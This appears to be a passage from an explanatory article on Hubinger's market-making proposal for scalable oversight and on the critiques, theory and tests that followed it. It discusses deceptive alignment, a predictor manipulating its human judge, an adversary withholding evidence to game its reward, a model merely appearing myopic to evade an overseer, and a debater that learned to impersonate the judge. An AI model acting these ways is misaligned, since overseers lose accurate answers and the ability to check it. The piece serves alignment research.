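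A commenter suspected that debate could also reach R under the assumption Hubinger made about smaller cases. Hubinger replied that the assumption was a step in his induction and that he had tried the same approach for debate without success. That attempt covered only argument trees small enough for H to judge.

### The proof with pointers

A pointer is a short reference to a text that may be enormous and may contain pointers of its own. Pointers let H work with a text far too long to read in full, by looking up only the part that matters.

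Hubinger's proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Every problem in R has a Turing machine that always stops with the correct yes or no answer. The tape may become extremely long, but each step changes only one symbol and moves the machine by at most one place, so H can check a step quickly if pointers stand for the tape on either side of the machine.

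H again accepts only two kinds of argument about any position of the machine. Adv can show that the next step ends the computation and what the answer is, or it can show which position the next step leads to and cite M's prediction of the answer from there. If the machine is one step from stopping, H can see the answer directly, so M has to predict it correctly. If it is two steps away, Adv can cite M's correct prediction for the position one step away, and so on back to the start. The citations can't be circular, because each one refers to a position closer to the end.

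Without pointers, H must be able to read everything an argument mentions. Hubinger's EXP proof therefore divides the computation into small questions, such as which symbol was in a certain place after a certain number of steps. Adv answers each one by citing M's answers about the previous step. A computation may run for 2^1000 steps, but each step number needs only about 1,000 binary digits, which H can read. For some problems in R, even the step numbers would be too long for H to read.

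Both proofs assume that H has a program that solves the problem and knows how to check each step. That is reasonable for adding a list of numbers, but nobody has such a program for deciding who painted a picture or whether democracy is a good idea, which are closer to the questions people would want M's help with.

### Real models and real judges

The proofs also need M to be exactly right about every smaller case. One commenter pointed out that a model that is usually right may still fail on long problems, because the chance of an error somewhere in the chain grows with its length. In the sum of 1,024 numbers, if M had an independent 99.9% chance of getting each of the 1,023 additions right, the whole chain would be correct only about 36% of the time. Hubinger replied that his results concerned the training signal with unlimited training data.

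Another commenter doubted that results about optimal models apply to the safety of real ones. At their optima, all these proposals would solve problems outside P, and nobody can build a machine that does this in practice, at least as the questions grow. So nobody can build the optimal models, and safety arguments that apply only to them do not cover the models people would actually train. Hubinger agreed that such arguments do not necessarily carry over, but did not think this had to be bad news. To him, it meant that researchers needed guarantees that hold away from the optimum, and he suggested treating the proofs as something like analogies for how powerful each method is in theory.

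The proofs have limits even as analogies. Nobody expects M to answer questions by simulating a Turing machine, for example. One participant noted that a person can solve a small puzzle from a class that is hard in general but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. The same participant found the original debate proof more persuasive than Hubinger's because it works by narrowing a disagreement, which is also how debate is meant to work between people.

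In June 2025, Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a test of which proofs might apply to human judges. A proof "relativises" if it still works when everyone involved can consult the same black box, which answers questions without revealing how. Human judgement is like such a box, since researchers can ask a person for a verdict but cannot write out their judgement as a formula. Irving argued that a proof should relativise before anyone relies on it for AI safety.

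One powerful prover can convince a weak verifier of any correct answer in PSPACE, but the method used to prove this result fails this test. It turns the question into algebra and evaluates it at values that correspond to no question a person could answer. Debate passes because the two players only take turns making claims, and the last claim can be one that a human judges. Cross-examination also passes, as does a version with two competing provers and pointers. Irving did not treat the pointer version as a practical proposal, since no computer has unlimited internal state. He has also said that R is probably the wrong class for market making once practical obstacles such as limited human data are included, but he had no formal model of this.

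Passing the test matters less if a single prover is sometimes enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives single-prover proofs that do relativise, provided that a small share of wrong answers from the black box would not change the computation's result, or that the box has a simple algebraic form. Human judgement might meet the first condition on questions where a few mistaken verdicts would not change the outcome.

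Other work on debate has replaced the ideal players and judge with more realistic ones. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, allows for human verdicts that are noisy and expensive. For a problem that takes T steps to solve directly, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, and the judge gives a fixed number of verdicts regardless of T. The honest side is significantly more likely to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) introduces a measure of how much of a debate transcript the judge has to inspect. Hubinger's market-making proofs don't account for M's computing time or the training M needs to answer all the smaller questions.

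Random mistakes by human judges are easier to deal with than systematic ones because they tend to cancel out over many verdicts. A shared bias does not cancel out, and a capable debater can steer towards it. Irving has discussed ways to strengthen debate against such bias, and UK AISI lists the bias as a major open problem for the correctness of debate's answers. Market making has the same weakness because M is trained to predict whatever H finally believes. If H has a bias that no argument can correct, even a perfectly accurate M's predictions will reproduce it.

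## Whether training would reach the intended result

At the intended equilibrium, M predicts H's final view from the start and no argument changes the prediction. Whether training reaches that equilibrium depends largely on what Adv learns from being rewarded for changing M's prediction. Researchers had discussed such rewards before Hubinger's post.

### Paying a liar for the truth

In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace considered how a buyer could hire an informant they don't trust to answer a question with two possible answers, such as whether open borders would destroy America. The buyer can check that any piece of evidence is real, but the informant chooses which pieces to show and could probably make a case for either answer.

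Grace proposed paying the informant each time the buyer changes their mind within a set period. An informant who stopped while the buyer was still wrong would miss a payment, because the remaining evidence would change the buyer's mind again. The most profitable strategy therefore leaves the buyer with the right answer, though perhaps without all the evidence.

In Grace's scheme, a buyer could avoid paying by privately learning the truth and never admitting they changed their mind. Grace proposed that the buyer commit to acting or betting on their official belief when the period ends. Market making doesn't need this commitment because Adv's reward comes from M's prediction. But Grace also assumed that the buyer can verify every piece of evidence, whereas market making relies on cross-examination.

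According to Hubinger, Paul Christiano eventually concluded that Grace's scheme was unworkable, because an informant who thinks ahead will split the evidence into arbitrarily small pieces to collect more payments. Adv could do something similar. In an invented example, M starts at 0.50 and takes every fact at face value, while Adv has five facts that each triple the odds of yes and five that each cut the odds to a third. If Adv gives the five favourable facts together and then the five unfavourable ones, the prediction rises to 0.996 and falls back to 0.50, for a total reward of 0.99. If it alternates single facts, the prediction swings between 0.50 and 0.75 ten times, for a total of 2.50. With a limited number of rounds, Adv might still be holding back something important when H has to answer.

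These totals use the simple reward for yes-or-no questions. The KL divergence that Hubinger chose for open questions gives much more weight to large moves, so presenting the facts in two batches earns 2.72, while alternating them earns 1.37. That formula removes the incentive to alternate in this example, but Hubinger did not rely on it.

### Why Hubinger wanted per-step myopia

He answered that Adv must be myopic per step. Such an Adv would give all five favourable facts at once, since 0.496 now is better than 0.25 now, and would ignore the larger total available later.

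Hubinger thought the myopia requirement was "more of a feature than a bug." He argued that almost any approach would need some form of myopia. In imitative amplification, for example, a model that looked ahead might learn to make the human who consults it easier to predict. Ordinary reinforcement learning probably needs per-episode myopia to avoid deceptive alignment.

Hubinger also thought per-step myopia would be easier to enforce than myopia over a whole debate. A debater is supposed to plan across the debate, so an overseer who finds it planning has to work out whether the plan extends past the debate's end. Adv isn't supposed to plan beyond its current argument, so an overseer only has to detect whether it is planning over several steps. Hubinger considered this the most significant inner alignment difference between the two methods.

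The distinction may be harder to draw for M. M has to predict where a long exchange of arguments will lead, and H may be someone who plans, so M could represent many future steps without having any plan of its own. In a comment on his November 2021 post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger explained that a myopic model may still contain a powerful optimization process. Myopia concerns the goal of that process. An overseer would therefore have to identify M's goal, not just notice that M is reasoning about the future.

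### The oversight term

Since cross-examination doesn't check M, Hubinger added a penalty to M's loss at each step:

L_M,t,oversight = Amp(M)("What is the probability that M(Q_t) is non-myopic?")

Q_t is the question with the arguments so far, and Amp(M) is H answering with M's help. If H puts the probability at 0.30, M's loss rises by 0.30, so a loss of 0.69 becomes 0.99. H answers the same question about Adv, and a second term adds that answer to Adv's loss, which should also discourage Adv from releasing evidence slowly.

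H is consulting M about whether M is safe, which makes sense only if the check begins before M has a reason to deceive H. Hubinger aimed to penalise non-myopia as it starts to appear, so that M never becomes deceptive. He hoped the check would become more accurate as M got better at predicting H's considered beliefs. For this to work, training has to include many questions about oversight. The penalty also depends on H's estimate of how myopic M is, so M could reduce it by merely appearing myopic. H would need transparency tools good enough to distinguish this from actual myopia.

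*AI safety via market making* acknowledges that developers could also add an overseer of this kind to debate or to most forms of amplification. In the comments, Hubinger was not optimistic about training without strong safeguards. He guessed that if developers simply scaled up current methods, the model would be deceptive, and if it wasn't, he expected it to pursue some odd substitute for the intended goal. He presented market making as a good target with properties that might make inner alignment easier, but did not claim to have solved the problem.

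### Predictions that make themselves true

M's objective could be harmful even though M only has to predict, because a prediction can affect the outcome. A predictor might then output whichever prediction is easiest to make come true. Hubinger called this kind of predictor a Predict-O-Matic, after a hypothetical machine. He wanted M to behave instead like a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody acted on its prediction.

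M could lower its loss by making H more certain, whether or not H was right. In the painting example, H's uncertainty kept M's loss from falling below 0.69. If H had been certain of either answer, M could have brought it close to zero. M can influence H because Adv can quote M's predictions in its arguments. Checking M for myopia is meant to rule out an M that takes this influence into account.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that offers more hope about predictors. It concerns harms that would require many false safety judgements, sustained across many queries and all consistent with one cover story. The paper argues that predictors disposed to cause such harms are rare at every level of training loss, and that training is unlikely to favour them if it takes no account of the consequences of predictions. Market making might not meet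 that condition, because the predictions M quotes can affect the answer that determines M's loss.

### Shah's coin example

Rohin Shah doubted that training would reach the intended equilibrium even with unlimited data and very capable models. If M is always right from the start, Adv never gets any reward. Adv would get more reward if M couldn't predict which arguments H would hear.

In his example, several coins are flipped and H has to say how many came up heads. M and Adv can see every coin, but H can look at only one at a time. H estimates the total by counting the heads seen so far and adding half a head for each unseen coin.

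As an illustration with small numbers, suppose there are ten coins and seven are heads. If Adv always reveals all ten, H answers 7, M learns to predict 7 immediately, and Adv earns nothing. Now suppose Adv reveals one coin at random and stops. H sees a head 70% of the time and answers 1 + 9/2 = 5.5. Otherwise H sees a tail and answers 4.5. M doesn't know which coin is coming, so its best average prediction is

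0.7 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 5.2.

Once the coin appears, M changes its prediction to 5.5 or 4.5. The average change is

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Adv's average reward is now 0.42 instead of zero, and a user who asks M how many heads there are gets 5.2 instead of 7. If M instead assigned probabilities to the two possible answers, Adv's average reward under KL divergence would be 0.61. Shah's original version has far more coins than rounds, and Adv reveals another random coin each round, which moves H's answer by 0.5.

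Hubinger replied that an Adv that holds back information to keep M uncertain is "highly non-myopic". Shah disagreed because, once M has adapted to this Adv, the Adv gets a higher expected reward at every individual step.

The disagreement came from that last condition. Suppose M has learned to expect all ten coins and predicts 7 whatever it has seen so far. Revealing one coin leaves the next prediction at 7, so Adv gains nothing from that step. Adv can earn the 0.42 reward only after training has taught M to expect a single random coin. An Adv that withheld coins to earn it would be considering how its own general behaviour had shaped M. Hubinger wanted Adv to treat M as fixed and choose the best argument for the current step. He compared this to causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. He thought a myopic model that also considered indirect connections, such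 as the one between Adv's general behaviour and M's predictions, could still become deceptive, while a fully causal one could not.

The stopping rule creates a problem regardless of Adv's objective. Hubinger proposed ending the loop when M's predictions stop changing. If M predicts 7 both before and after the first coin, the loop could end there and H might have to answer after seeing only one coin. Training would then penalise M for predicting 7. In the version where H's final answer serves as the last prediction, even a causal Adv would earn a reward for the gap between M's prediction and H's answer. A fixed number of rounds avoids an early stop, but there must be enough rounds for Adv to reveal every coin.

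### How to train a causal Adv

Shah asked how developers would train an Adv that was myopic in Hubinger's sense. Hubinger suggested starting with a policy gradient method, which makes outputs more likely if they earned a high reward, and counting only the reward from the current step. Training would then give Adv no incentive to look further ahead, but Adv might still consider its indirect effect on M. To prevent this, Hubinger proposed the oversight term and cross-examination with transparency tools, but said it was "still pretty unknown" whether they would work.

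Shah thought market making would fail because training wouldn't reach the intended result. He pointed out that it isn't a standard optimization problem or a two-player game, because Adv is trained on one step at a time while its arguments change what it sees at the next step. Debate is a zero-sum game, and Shah thought it could be proved that self-play reaches its Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. He expected a similar proof that imitative amplification would learn the right answer in the coin example.

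Debate has an advantage here because researchers can say what its training is supposed to converge to, which is an equilibrium of a zero-sum game. But training may not reach one. In rock-paper-scissors, which is also zero-sum, two players who keep switching to the best reply will cycle forever, and only some learning methods converge. An equilibrium may also favour persuasive falsehoods, which is Hubinger's outer alignment worry.

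Shah mentioned a strategy for H that would solve the coin problem, but thought it unreasonable to expect H to find such a strategy for every question. He said at the end of the exchange that he might write some simple code to test the example.

Later theoretical work changes the timing of Adv's reward. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) considers an event with a 10% chance of happening. A persuasive claim raises the buyer's estimate to 40%, and some missing context would lower it to 20%. If the buyer pays immediately, based on how much the information seems to have improved the forecast, a seller who knows both the claim and the context earns twice as much by leaving out the context.

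In their mechanism, which they describe as a generalization of market making, a new copy of the model writes each argument. No copy receives a reward until the arguments end, and the evaluator then judges each contribution in light of everything said. In the equilibrium they derive, the first copy gives information that no later copy could gain by overturning, and the others add nothing. Unlike Adv in Shah's objection, a later copy can't raise its reward by making an earlier prediction less certain.

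The model can still fail to give the best information. In one of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's examples, a correct argument has a misleading rebuttal with a low cost, and answering that rebuttal has a cost of 100, so the first copy doesn't give the correct argument. The delayed reward also seems to sacrifice the property Hubinger valued most, because each copy now has to consider what later copies will do. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh did not train models with this mechanism.

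### The tests in 2024 and 2025

Cameron Holmes's June 2024 notebook is a toy implementation of the proposal with no training step. It won a prize on an AI alignment course, but Holmes said it fell short of evaluating the proposal.

The larger test, by Gho and colleagues, came in November 2025. It also relied on prompting alone, and used the same model as both M and Adv in each run. M gave a claim, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1. Adv then wrote one sentence meant to move that number as far as possible, "without making up information." M answered again after seeing Adv's arguments. The stopping rule allowed a run to end with the successive numbers 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60, even though M had gone from no to yes.

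They tried this on sixteen models and five sets of questions with known answers. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, Scruples contains everyday moral dilemmas, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests general knowledge. The other two, from a collection called ETHICS, cover moral common sense and justice. The table gives the average change in accuracy from M's first answer to its last, in percentage points.

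| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 6.08 | 6.05 | 6.67 | 6.05 | 9.99 |
| GPT | 2.74 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.77 | −1.00 |
| Llama 3 | 5.00 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.66 | −0.86 |

The results behind these averages vary widely. Llama's gain on TruthfulQA came mostly from its 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three improved by about 1 point on average. The two open-weight GPT models got worse in eight of their ten tests. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most, because they can follow the arguments and still have room to improve.

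Some of the gain may come from giving M more attempts. The baseline was M's first answer, so the results don't show how much M would have improved by reconsidering its answer several times without Adv.

Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, although debate produced larger relative gains in some configurations. In their main text, they don't give the debate scores or explain how the debates worked, so the comparison is weak evidence for preferring either method.

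The experiment can't settle Hubinger and Shah's dispute about what the models would learn. Adv received no reward, M did not adapt to Adv, and neither model could learn over many runs that withholding information is rewarded. The instruction not to invent anything also made the dishonesty that cross-examination is meant to control much less likely. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith and did not test deceptive traders. Prompted tests can miss serious failures that emerge in training. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, for example, Alice learned during training to impersonate the judge.

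Without a human H, the experiment also had no final human answer for M to predict. The researchers compared M's answers with an answer key, which measures accuracy but doesn't show whether M can predict what a person would conclude. They also measured the gain from M's first answer to its last, whereas Hubinger wanted training to improve the first prediction, because that is the one users would see. If training succeeded completely, the gain would be zero.

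### Influence on later work

Market making has had more influence as part of the literature on debate than as a separate method. In his 2023 slides on work in progress, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman named Hubinger's post as one of several sources for Anthropic's debate agenda. He didn't specify what Anthropic took from it. The experiments he described kept the structure of debate, with two opposing debaters whose reward depended on the judge's confidence in their answers. Training raised an AI judge's accuracy from 73% to 78% on questions about stories it could see only in excerpts.

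The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) also classes market making as a variant of debate, in which the debater tries to change the judge's belief as much as possible. The AI Alignment Forum's *Market making (AI safety technique)* page has no description of the method and lists only three posts. One is Hubinger's original, and another is *Learning the smooth prior*, by Irving, Shah and Hubinger.

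According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there was no documented case as of October 2026 of a leading AI company using debate or related oversight protocols in production.
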